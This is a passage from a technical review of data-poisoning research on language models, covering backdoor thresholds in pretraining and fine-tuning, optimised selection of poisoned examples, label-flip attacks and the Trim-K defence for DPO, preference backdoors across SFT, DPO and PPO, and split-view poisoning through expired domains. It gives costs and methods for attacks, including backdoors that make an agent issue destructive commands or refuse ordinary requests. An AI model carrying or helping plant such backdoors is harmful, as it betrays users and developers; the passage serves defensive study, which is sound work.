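Smaller amounts of poison did much worse. Hu and colleagues tried them only with the weaker trigger, on the 4-billion-parameter model, and with a single run for each amount:

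| Share of pretraining tokens | Approximate number of documents | Prompts on which any of 32 attempts succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The slightly higher rate at the bottom of the table is probably noise. With ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, the agent issued the command on about one prompt in 70, given 32 tries. That is a poor backdoor, but it might still have some use to an attacker whose trigger reaches thousands of users.

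Hu and colleagues used a single dataset size, so whenever they reduced the number of poisoned documents, they also reduced the share. Their results therefore can't establish that the share itself matters. They do show that the amount of poison an attacker needs depends heavily on the goal and on how the attacker writes the documents. At the same 0.1%, a different style lowered success with the stronger trigger from 92.7% to 3.2%. Success also varied by chance, ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% with that trigger across three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seeds.

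Larger models were more vulnerable. With the stronger trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, although all three had trained on the same number of tokens. This supports the idea that larger models learn more from each poisoned example. It is unclear how far the trend continues, because even the largest models in these experiments were small. The largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained had 13 billion parameters, while Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 has a trillion. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues still described what happens at production scale as an open question.

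*SilentCall* (2026) offers a cleaner test of count against share for a harder goal, though in fine-tuning. It reports 161 training runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in an agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and a run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples predicted the outcome, while their share of the data did not. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is weaker evidence about scale than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, where it varied a hundredfold.

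A fixed number of examples may be enough for a given backdoor, but the number differs between backdoors. This difference matters to an attacker who has to get text past a crawler and its filters. Graf and colleagues estimate that a web comment has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts, and 500,000 documents would take about 385 million, which is more than a sixth of the number of pages in Common Crawl's September 2026 archive.

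### Changing ordinary behaviour may depend on the share

An attacker may want to change a model's preferences rather than plant a backdoor. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on innocuous-looking answers that carried a hidden preference, in this case for Catholicism, and measured how often the models then named Catholicism as a favourite. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both were 40% poison, but the larger dataset needed twice as many poisoned examples for the same effect. Draganov and colleagues contrast this with the 250-document result.

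The evidence is thin, since the comparison covers one model, one target and a twofold difference in size. But there is a good reason to expect the attack to need more poisoned documents when there is more clean data. The attack has no trigger, so it has to change how the model answers ordinary questions, and every clean example also trains the model to do the same. Unlike the harmless requests in the Llama experiments, the clean data here counteracts the attack, and this effect grows with the amount of clean data.

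As in the lethal dose conjecture, the attacker has to outweigh the clean examples that bear on the behaviour. A fixed number of documents is therefore a better measure for an invented trigger, while a share is better for behaviour that the clean data keeps reinforcing. That share should be calculated from the relevant examples, because the share of the whole dataset can be very misleading.

*PoisonForge* tests an attack without a trigger, which tries to make a model insert a chosen word, such as a country or a year, whenever a user asks for a particular kind of task, like writing a poem from a title. The benchmark covers 12 models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on ten poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones. On the poem task, the chosen word appeared in 38.8% of outputs, averaged over all models and versions of the attack. With the most effective version for each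 model, the rate exceeded 70% in 11 of the 12 models. The averages on two story-writing tasks were lower, at 22.0% and 12.3%. Model size made no significant difference.

The attacker's ten examples made up 1% of the fine-tuning dataset, but they were its only examples of the target task, writing poems from titles. The clean examples all came from 20 other tasks. The same ten examples might do much less harm if a developer's data already included several hundred good poems, although *PoisonForge* does not test this.

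Even the number of poisoned examples does not fully determine how well an attack works. The success rate roughly doubled when each poisoned answer contained the chosen word five times instead of once. It fell as the model had to write longer answers, from 33.7% for 100-word answers to 11.4% for 1,000-word answers.

The training method had an even larger effect. Most of the *PoisonForge* runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA but only 4.7% when the researchers updated all of the model's parameters. They suggest that full fine-tuning spreads the poison's influence too thinly. A simpler explanation may be that their LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times higher, since Souly and colleagues had found that higher learning rates make poison more effective. Until someone repeats the comparison at equal learning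 rates, developers should be cautious about treating full fine-tuning as a defence.

### Choosing the examples can replace quantity

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers generated poisoned examples or sampled them from a pool, without checking which ones worked best together. A real attacker could choose them more carefully. To test how much the choice matters, Muhamed and colleagues kept the model, clean data, trigger, goal and number of poisoned examples the same and changed only which examples they used. Across three goals on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

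Finding the best set is hard because an attacker can choose nine examples from a pool of 900 in about 10²¹ ways, and testing one set means fine-tuning a model. Scoring the examples one at a time doesn't solve the problem, since those that work well alone may be redundant together. In one case, repeating the best single example four times gave 0% success, while a well-chosen set of four gave 76%. Muhamed and colleagues instead tested several hundred random sets and trained a small language model on the results to predict how well any set would work. They used it to rank hundreds of thousands of new sets, ran real tests on the few most promising, added those results to the predictor's training data, and repeated the process.

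| Goal | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Average random set | Best of 1,500 random sets | Learned selection, 1,500 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse ordinary requests | 4 | 200 | 4% | 39% | 72% |
| Output a destructive command | 5 | 100 | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Agree to harmful requests | 2 | 100 | 28% | 52% | 67% |

Each of these small tests took about three minutes on one graphics processor, so 1,500 of them take roughly 75 GPU-hours. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that a search costs $75 to $150. For that price, an attacker limited to four examples could raise the success rate of the refusal attack from 4% to 72%. An attack model that limits the number of examples should therefore also specify how much computing the attacker can use to choose them.

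An attacker can run part of the search at small scale. Muhamed and colleagues trained their predictor on the small tests, then used it to pick sets of five or nine examples for longer fine-tuning runs with 900 or 1,000 clean examples. After about ten full-scale tests, it found sets that succeeded 58% to 80% of the time, compared with 20% to 34% for the average random set. The attacker also does not need access to the model's internals. On Kimi-K2.5, which the researchers could access only through a fine-tuning service, two well-chosen examples among 200 clean ones succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 16% for the average random pair. Sets chosen for one model worked less reliably on others. They beat the best of ten random sets on six of nine other models for two of the goals, and on four of the nine for the third.

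Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents failed, but they did not optimise the set, and another 100 might have worked. Such experiments can show that a number of bad examples is enough, but not that a smaller number is safe. Certificates can show that a number is safe because they hold for every possible set of poisoned examples within the budget. This is one reason certified budgets are so much smaller than experimental thresholds.

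Selection is much harder to use in pretraining, which Muhamed and colleagues did not test. Hu and colleagues' smallest model took 2.2 days to pretrain on eight GPUs, or more than 400 GPU-hours. A search with 1,500 such runs would take over 600,000 GPU-hours and cost around a million dollars at the hourly price implied by Muhamed and colleagues' estimate. An attacker could reduce the cost by testing on much smaller models or by continuing from an existing checkpoint, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia, but nobody knows whether the chosen documents would then work on the target model.

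An attacker on the open web also cannot decide which documents survive crawling and filtering. If 0.13% of documents get through, a carefully matched set of 250 will almost certainly lose nearly all of its documents. Someone who writes fine-tuning examples for a developer has far more control over what goes in, and may need only a few well-chosen examples.

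## How much corrupted preference data do defences allow for, and how much do attacks need?

Someone who writes fine-tuning examples can choose every word, but an annotator who compares two answers usually controls only which one counts as better. The simplest attack on preference data is therefore to flip that choice, so that training pushes the chatbot towards the worse answer. For DPO, the effect of a single flip has an exact formula in a simplified model.

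### What one flipped label does

Written out in full, the DPO loss for a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), where z = β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_sft(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_sft(y⁻ | x) ) ].

The quantity z is positive if the trained model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the SFT model does. Flipping the label turns z into −z.

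Most proofs about flipped labels replace the chatbot with a log-linear model. A frozen language model turns each prompt x and answer y into a fixed list of numbers, ψ(x, y). Training learns only the weights θ, one for each number. An answer's probability is proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)), so answers with a higher weighted sum are more likely.

Let v = ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻) be the difference between the two answers. The gradient of the loss, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, is −β(1 − σ(z))v with the correct label and βσ(z)v with the flipped one. A flip therefore changes the gradient by

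βσ(z)v + β(1 − σ(z))v = βv.

The terms with σ(z) cancel, so flipping a label always changes the push on the model by 1, whatever the model has learned so far. If the model is undecided and σ(z) is 0.5, the correct label pushes it towards the better answer with a strength of 0.5, and the flipped label pushes it away with the same strength. If the model has mostly learned the preference and σ(z) is 0.9, the correct label pushes it towards the better answer with a strength of only 0.1, but the flipped label pushes it away with a strength of 0.9.

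A defender can therefore calculate, before training, how much damage each flip could do. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) calls the length of βv the pair's impact score, s. A pair of nearly identical answers has a score close to zero, and no score can exceed 2β. A flip reverses the direction of v without changing its length, so the defender can calculate every score correctly even from poisoned data.

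### A defence against mistakes can magnify an attack

Annotators also pick the wrong answer by accident. *Provably Robust DPO*, by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), corrects for such mistakes on the assumption that every label has the same chance ρ of being wrong. It replaces the loss ℓ(z) with

[ (1 − ρ) ℓ(z) − ρ ℓ(−z) ] / (1 − 2ρ).

The label is right with probability 1 − ρ, in which case the formula applies as written, and wrong with probability ρ, in which case z and −z are swapped. Averaging the two cases cancels every ℓ(−z) term and leaves ℓ(z), the loss on the true label. This works only if the developer knows ρ in advance and labelling mistakes don't depend on what the pair contains.

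An attacker's flips depend on what the pair contains. In 2024, Debmalya Mandal and colleagues studied training with a reward model when an adversary can choose which fraction ε of the pairs to corrupt. Their method doesn't require the errors to be random, but it does require an upper bound on ε. Yang and colleagues group this work with the random-noise methods and describe their own method as the first DPO defence against strategically chosen flips.

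The difference matters because Chowdhury's correction increases the effect of every label. By the same calculation as before, one flip now changes the gradient by βv/(1 − 2ρ), so at an assumed error rate ρ of 30%, each flip has 2.5 times its usual effect. This does little harm when mistakes are random, because they mostly cancel, but an attacker chooses flips that all change the gradient in the same direction.

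Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. They describe that share as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what real attackers do. They used KL divergence to measure how far each model was from one trained on clean data. The divergence is zero when two models give every answer the same probability. When the flips were random, Chowdhury's correction reduced the divergence from 0.041 to 0.010, the best result of any method. When they chose the flips to steer the model towards a particular target, the correction raised the divergence from 0.289 to 1.079.

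Another noise defence, Dr. DPO, gives less weight to pairs that the model fits badly, since those are more likely to be mistakes. It also backfired, with a divergence of 1.066. Once a model has started to learn from the flipped pairs, unflipped pairs that contradict them fit badly and get less weight.

### Trim-K deletes the pairs that could do the most harm

Yang and colleagues' own method, Trim-K, doesn't try to work out which labels the attacker flipped.

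1. The defender chooses K, an upper bound on the number of flipped labels.
2. The defender calculates the impact score of each of the N pairs.
3. The defender deletes the K pairs with the highest scores, whether or not their labels look suspicious.
4. DPO trains on the remaining N − K pairs.

Let S be the sum of the K deleted scores and δ the highest score that remains. Yang and colleagues prove that, for any attack with at most K flips, the average gradient differs from the one on the full clean dataset by at most

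(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first part accounts for the clean information the defender throws away, and the second for an attacker who avoided every deleted pair, so that all K flips survive.

Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and every impact score is 0.1. With K = 100, both S and Kδ are 10, so the bound is 20/10,000 + 10/9,900, or about 0.003. With K = 1,000, the bound is 200/10,000 + 100/9,000, or about 0.031.

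Ordinary DPO has a simpler bound. Each flipped label changes the total gradient by at most its impact score, so K flips can change the average gradient by at most S/N.

| Flips allowed, K | Bound with Trim-K | Bound for ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.010 |

In this example, the guarantee for Trim-K is three times weaker than the guarantee for doing nothing. It can never be stronger, because the Trim-K formula adds two terms to S/N that are never negative. The theorem gives a valid limit on the damage under Trim-K, but it does not show that Trim-K reduces it.

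Trim-K makes more sense when a few pairs have much higher scores than the rest. If 100 pairs score 1 and the others score 0.01, deleting the top 100 reduces the maximum harm that surviving flips can do from 0.01 to 0.0001. The full bound is still 0.0102 because it includes the maximum possible harm from losing those 100 pairs. If the other 9,900 pairs contain much the same information, the actual harm from losing them is far smaller. A tighter version of the theorem uses the actual harm, but a defender would need the clean labels to calculate it.

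### From the gradient to the model's behaviour

A developer cares more about the finished model than the gradient. Yang and colleagues bound how far an attack can move the model's weights θ by dividing the gradient bound by μ, which measures how sharply the loss curves in its flattest direction. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small change in the gradient can move the weights a long way.

Yang and colleagues' experiments described each answer with 384 numbers. With that many dimensions, impact scores of 0.1 and β = 1, μ in the example can be at most 0.25 × 0.01/384, or about 0.0000065. Dividing 0.003 by this gives a limit of about 460 units on how far an attack can move the weights. Clean training in their main experiment moved the weights only about 20 units from where they started, so this limit is almost uninformative.

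They can strengthen the guarantee by adding a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖², that pulls the weights back towards their starting point θ_ref. This raises μ by λ but also biases the result, even without an attack. With λ = 0.001, the value they used, and weights that stay within 20 units of the start, the limit in the example falls from 460 to about 23, which would still allow an attack to undo everything the model learned.

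The theorem also covers only flipped labels in a log-linear model. It does not apply to an attacker who adds a trigger to the prompts or writes new answers. In a neural network, the effect of a flip changes during training, so a score calculated at the start may become inaccurate.

### How Trim-K did in tests

The method can still work better than its guarantee. The table shows Yang and colleagues' results on the 160,000 pairs, again as divergence from a model trained on clean data. K was the true number of flips, which was 48,000 under attack and zero with no attack.

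| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact pairs flipped | Flips aimed at a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that it deletes. An attacker who knew about the defence would avoid those pairs. Against the targeted attack, Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and did worse than ordinary DPO. It also removed so much clean data that the flipped share of the remaining data fell only from 30% to 25%.

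Against the same attack, most of the improvement came from the penalty, which reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming reduced it further, to 0.118. Two methods designed for shifts in the data rather than attacks did slightly better, at 0.103 and 0.107. Their divergence was nearly the same without an attack, because they always keep the model some distance from what ordinary DPO would learn.

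Yang and colleagues also tested a small neural network under the same kind of attack. Trimming alone again made the result worse, raising the divergence from 0.213 to 0.297. The penalty alone lowered it to 0.141, and trimming with the penalty lowered it to 0.115.

### What happens when the defender gets K wrong

The guarantee no longer holds if K is too low, but setting K too high makes the defender throw away useful data. To measure that loss, Yang and colleagues trained on clean data with K set to 48,000. Deleting 30% of the pairs produced a divergence of 0.018. Keeping the high-impact pairs but giving them less weight produced 0.007. Both are small next to the 0.155 caused by the attack on high-impact pairs, so a cautious defender would not lose much on this dataset.

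In a separate test, they flipped 20% of the labels in sets of 6,000 pairs and varied only the K that the defender assumed. The test used Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH) and UltraFeedback. The divergences below aren't comparable with those in the previous table, because this test compared the models on two answers per prompt instead of 100.

| Dataset and method | Assumed K: 0% | 8% | 32% |
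|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Trim-K | 0.074 | 0.081 | 0.089 |
| SHP, Trim-K with penalty | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| HH, Trim-K | 0.082 | 0.087 | 0.110 |
| HH, Trim-K with penalty | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback, Trim-K | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.060 |
| UltraFeedback, Trim-K with penalty | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.029 |

Without the penalty, deleting more pairs made the result worse, even when K was high enough for the guarantee to hold. The choice of K barely mattered when the penalty was used.

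Yang and colleagues also tested whether a defender could choose K by seeing which value works best. Even when the defender had the unrealistic advantage of a model trained on clean data to compare against, only 15 of the 36 chosen values were at or above the true 20%. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice was K = 0 in eight of nine runs. A defender who tunes K for performance may therefore pick a value for which the guarantee does not hold. The defender has to set K using information from outside the training process, such as a limit on how many pairs each annotator can label.

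Whether the defence helped depended on the size of the attack. With 5% of labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty ended up further from the clean model than ordinary DPO on all three datasets, with a divergence of 0.030 against 0.015 on SHP. With 20% flipped, it ended up closer on all three, with 0.038 against 0.076 on SHP. Other defences are designed for similarly large budgets. *TPO* (2026) proposes another robust form of DPO and tests it with 10% to 40% of the pairs swapped.

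### Changing the whole policy takes a share of the data

These tests measure an attack that tries to change the model's answers in general. Theory suggests that the number of flips this takes should be a share of the data instead of a fixed number. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives a lower bound for log-linear DPO. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for training on preferences.) The attacker picks target weights and wants training to converge to them. At those weights, the clean data has a total gradient g, which the flips have to cancel. Each flip contributes at most 2β, so an exact attack needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips.

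Because g is a total over the whole dataset, it grows with the dataset. Suppose each clean pair adds 0.01 to g on average and each flip has an impact of 0.1. The attacker then needs at least 1,000 flips with 10,000 pairs and at least 10,000 flips with 100,000 pairs, which is 10% of the data in both cases.

Clean data does little to counteract an invented trigger, so the bound for a backdoor stays small however large the dataset becomes. This is consistent with the earlier experiments.

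*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds new pairs instead of flipping existing ones. This attacker knows the full training set and can write answers with any difference v. Even then, according to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number of added pairs needed to mislead the model grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. The proof is reassuring for a developer worried about an attacker who wants to replace the model's entire policy, meaning its probabilities for every answer to every prompt. It is less reassuring if the attacker only wants harmful answers after a trigger.

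Attackers can also replace one set of label flips with a smaller set that produces the same reward model, as Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) show in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. In their main setting, the reward model scores answers using n fixed features, and training depends on the N labels only through n weighted sums. When n is much smaller than N, many sets of flips give the same sums, so the attacker can choose the smallest. For example, ten flips might have the same effect as 100 if the answers being compared differ ten times as much along the same direction.

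A developer who trusts an annotator with k labels should therefore plan for the most damaging use of those labels, which may steer the reward model much further than k ordinary mistakes. However, Kusaka and colleagues' theory unrealistically assumes that the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset and change any label by a fraction. A real annotator sees only the pairs the company assigns and must choose one answer or the other.

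### Choosing which labels to flip

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters which preference pairs are corrupted. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs, most of which teach safe behaviour, with 0.5% to 5% of the labels flipped. They chose which pairs to flip at random, by how far apart a clean reward model scored the two answers, or by how strongly the pair activated safety-related features inside the reward model. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter model's score on a standard safety benchmark, where the clean model scored 92.3.

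| Labels flipped | Random | Largest score gap | Safety features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (about 510) | 93.2 | 89.9 | 83.1 |
| 1% (about 1,020) | 91.9 | 86.1 | 79.7 |
| 5% (about 5,100) | 92.8 | 77.7 | 71.8 |

Random flips had almost no effect, even at 5%. Flipping 510 well-chosen labels did far more damage than flipping 5,100 random ones. The feature-based attack was also harder to notice. The model's score on ordinary chat stayed at 91.3 with 5% of the labels flipped, while the attack based on score gaps reduced it from 89.4 to 57.5.

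The results show what an attacker with access to the whole dataset could do, but someone who labels a small part of it can only choose among the pairs they label. Shi and colleagues tested the reward models without using them to train a chatbot, and damage to a reward model does not always affect a chatbot trained with it.

### Backdoors need about 1% to 2% of the pairs under DPO

The first preference backdoor attacks poisoned a small share of the data. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that an attacker could poison a reward model's training data so that the model preferred harmful answers whenever the prompt contained a trigger. In 2024, Pankayaraj Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO was easier to poison than PPO, and reported harmful behaviour when about 0.5% of the preference pairs were poisoned.

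Sanderson and colleagues have since tested such attacks across a whole training pipeline, using three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. During SFT, the attacker added a trigger to some harmful requests and replaced the refusals with compliant answers. During preference training, the attacker added the same trigger to some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The researchers chose the poisoned examples at random.

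These are the results for the smallest Qwen model after SFT and DPO:

| Poison in SFT (share of refusal examples) | Poison in DPO (share of pairs) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Poisoning only the SFT data failed because clean DPO disabled the backdoor. Poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs worked on most requests. Moving a third of that budget to SFT raised success to 100%, and the model learned the backdoor in fewer training steps.

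Sanderson and colleagues describe the last row as the same total budget as 1.5% in DPO alone, but its SFT and DPO percentages refer to different datasets. In SFT, 0.5% of the 4,500 refusal examples is only about 23. With a preference set of 100,000 pairs, an attacker who moved from 1.5% to 1% in DPO would flip 500 fewer pairs in return for poisoning those 23 examples. Splitting the attack would therefore require far fewer poisoned examples, even though the percentages add up to the same total.

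The order of the stages matters too. Moving more of the poison to SFT, with 2% there and 0.5% in DPO, lowered the attack's success rate to 60.8%, even though the percentages add up to more. DPO comes after SFT and so has more influence on the model's final behaviour, which means an attacker with access to the preference data should put most of the poison there.

On a set of 100,000 pairs, 1% is 1,000 pairs, the full allowance of two annotators in the earlier example. That is more than 100 times the nine bad pairs that Ghitu and Wicker could certify against. Trim-K could run with K = 1,000, but its theorem would not cover this attack, because the attacker changes the prompts as well as the labels. Tests of Trim-K also suggest that, at 1%, the defence would distort the model more than it protected it.

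Sanderson and colleagues varied the share of poison but not the number of clean pairs, so their experiment does not show how the budget changes with the size of the preference set. If preference backdoors behave like those in SFT, an attack on a larger dataset would need about the same number of poisoned pairs, which would be a smaller share of the data.

The advantage of splitting the poison also depends on using the same trigger throughout. In another test, separate attackers poisoned SFT and DPO with different triggers. Each trigger had some effect on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the DPO trigger's effect was much stronger. When a prompt contained both triggers, the model behaved almost as if it contained only the DPO one. Attackers who don't coordinate therefore add more backdoors, but they don't clearly help each other's backdoors work.

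### PPO is harder to poison

With PPO, poisoned preference data can only influence the chatbot through the reward model, and the attack needed more poison in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. Flipping 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect without a backdoor from SFT, and an SFT backdoor disappeared if the reward model was clean. Poisoning both stages, with 2% of the refusal examples and 5% of the preference pairs, produced a strong attack on the larger models. The smallest Qwen model resisted even with 10% of the pairs poisoned.

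A likely reason is that PPO trains the chatbot only on its own answers. A poisoned reward model may score harmful answers highly, but a chatbot that always refuses never produces one to be scored. The SFT backdoor leads the chatbot to produce harmful answers when the prompt contains the trigger, and the poisoned reward model then reinforces them.

Running clean DPO between SFT and PPO suppressed the SFT backdoor before the reward model could revive it. A backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO. Clean data at one stage can therefore protect against poison from an earlier stage, but a developer who checks only the last stage could miss an existing backdoor.

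The comparison between DPO and PPO isn't perfectly controlled. Sanderson and colleagues updated all the weights in DPO but used LoRA for PPO. They also set β, the constant that holds the model close to its starting point, to 0.1 in DPO and 0.3 in PPO. Some of PPO's resistance may come from those settings. Nika and colleagues' results point the other way. In their simplified models, the further the attacker's target is from the starting policy, the more DPO tends to stay near the start compared with training through a reward model. Their analysis assumes that the learner finds the best policy for the poisoned reward, so it leaves out the difficulty of discovering harmful answers by trial and error.

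### A model can learn a preference without acting on it

DPO attacks do not always work well either. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data so that the preferred answer expressed a negative view of AI and the rejected answer gave similar information without that view. On new prompts, the attack succeeded 30% of the time with a Pythia model and only 7% with a Qwen model. Ghitu and Wicker's attack had reached 48.9% with the same share of poisoned data.

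After training, the models favoured the attacker's answer on 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%. But the DPO loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, so a model can lower it by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the attacker's answer likely enough to appear in practice.

This may explain why a smaller share was enough for Sanderson and colleagues. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions can already comply with requests, so the attack only has to stop it from refusing. Making a model express an opinion it would otherwise rarely express is a bigger change. An amount of corrupted preference data that is too small for one of these goals may therefore be enough for the other.

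### Some training uses no preference labels

Developers can avoid preference labels where a program can check the answers. In one method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a rule scores them, and training favours those that score higher than the rest. The rule might check whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. Sanderson and colleagues note that an attacker then has no preference labels to corrupt. But no simple rule can check whether a reply is tactful or a refusal is appropriate, so developers still need preferences or other judgements for much of alignment.

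Clean rewards also do not necessarily remove a backdoor already in the model. Given 32 attempts, the weaker trigger in Hu and colleagues' coding agent worked on 22.5% of prompts after SFT, 24.2% after DPO and 20.0% after GRPO.

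## How much of a dataset can be controlled through expired domains?

An attacker needs access to the annotation process to corrupt preference data. Web data has no such barrier, and an attacker can change one kind of web dataset after its makers have finished it.

### Why some datasets are lists of web addresses

Many of the largest public image datasets are lists of web addresses where the images can be found. LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION released in 2022, lists more than five billion image addresses with a caption for each. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies would raise copyright and privacy problems, so users download them from the original websites. *DataComp* (2023) introduced a longer list, CommonPool, with 12.8 billion entries. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that anyone who wants to use CommonPool has to scrape the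 web again.

In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the content at a web address on a dataset's list after the dataset's makers have recorded it and before a user downloads it. The list stays the same, but the user receives whatever the attacker has put in place of the harmless photograph the makers saw.

Buying the domain is the simplest way to take control of an address. A domain's holder only rents it, and if the holder stops paying, anyone else can rent it. The new holder then controls every address on that domain and doesn't need to know when the next user will download the dataset.

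Buying an expired domain on a dataset's published list avoids most of the difficulty of poisoning a web crawl. Graf and colleagues follow planted text through crawling, extraction and filtering, and very little of it survives. The dataset's makers have already selected the addresses on a published list. In the earlier formula K = pM/c, the inclusion probability p is therefore close to 1 for anyone who downloads the list after the attacker buys the domain, unless they check or filter the images. It is zero for anyone who downloaded the list earlier.

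### What $60 and $1,000 could buy

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, introduced the attack and measured how much of ten datasets it could reach. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar, a company that sells domain names, offered it in August 2022. They excluded names held by speculators, which are often expensive and slow to buy.

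They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and added up what an attacker could control for a given sum, using prices from July 2023. They later added three datasets released in 2023. The table shows ten of the thirteen datasets, and its last column is the buyable share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Approximate number of buyable images |
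|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
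| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.24% | 0.02% | 55,000 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | 0.01% | 35,000 |

The shares of each dataset that an attacker could buy are minimums, partly because Carlini and colleagues asked for prices only on the 10,000 domains with the most images in each dataset. Elsewhere they give a slightly higher range for the share that $1,000 could buy, from 0.02% to 0.79%.

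For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images at 0.15 cents each. Domains cost around $10 each, so $60 buys only about six, and those few abandoned websites must have hosted thousands of the listed images each.

Older datasets tend to have a larger share of images for sale because more of their domains have expired, but large modern datasets offer far more images for the same money. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of about 600 images in FaceScrub and 230,000 in LAION-2B-en, although the share was 60 times higher in FaceScrub. LAION-2B-en is therefore the better target for an attack that needs a fixed number of examples.

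Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some websites had disappeared in the meantime.

An attacker with unlimited money who buys only expired domains could control roughly 0.71% of LAION-400M at most, or about 2.9 million images. Split-view poisoning in general isn't limited to this share, because a website's existing owner or someone who hacks the site can also replace its images. The lookups also counted a domain as live if a new owner had already registered it.

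Still, any developer who uses such a list can repeat the lookups and the price search to measure an attacker's budget for one route into one dataset. Most budgets in the literature that are stated as a share of the data are based on less evidence.

### Who downloads the lists

Controlling an address helps an attacker only if someone downloads the image from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the ten datasets, three with the most images and three chosen at random, and recorded the visitors for a year from August 2022. Their server returned an error instead of an image, so they didn't poison anyone's data.

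The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. To count as downloading a dataset, an IP address had to request at least 90% of the dataset's images on the six purchased domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. For CC3M, these rules reduced the count from 2,401 IP addresses a month to 64.

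In six months of data, Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. LAION-400M had at least ten of these a month. People downloaded the billion-image lists less often because they usually worked with smaller subsets.

An attacker who buys expired domains can't choose who later downloads the dataset. A company that downloaded LAION-400M in 2021 and kept its copy can't be poisoned this way, however many domains the attacker buys. The method is therefore better suited to harming whoever next downloads a public dataset than to attacking a particular developer.

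### A thousand images per target were enough

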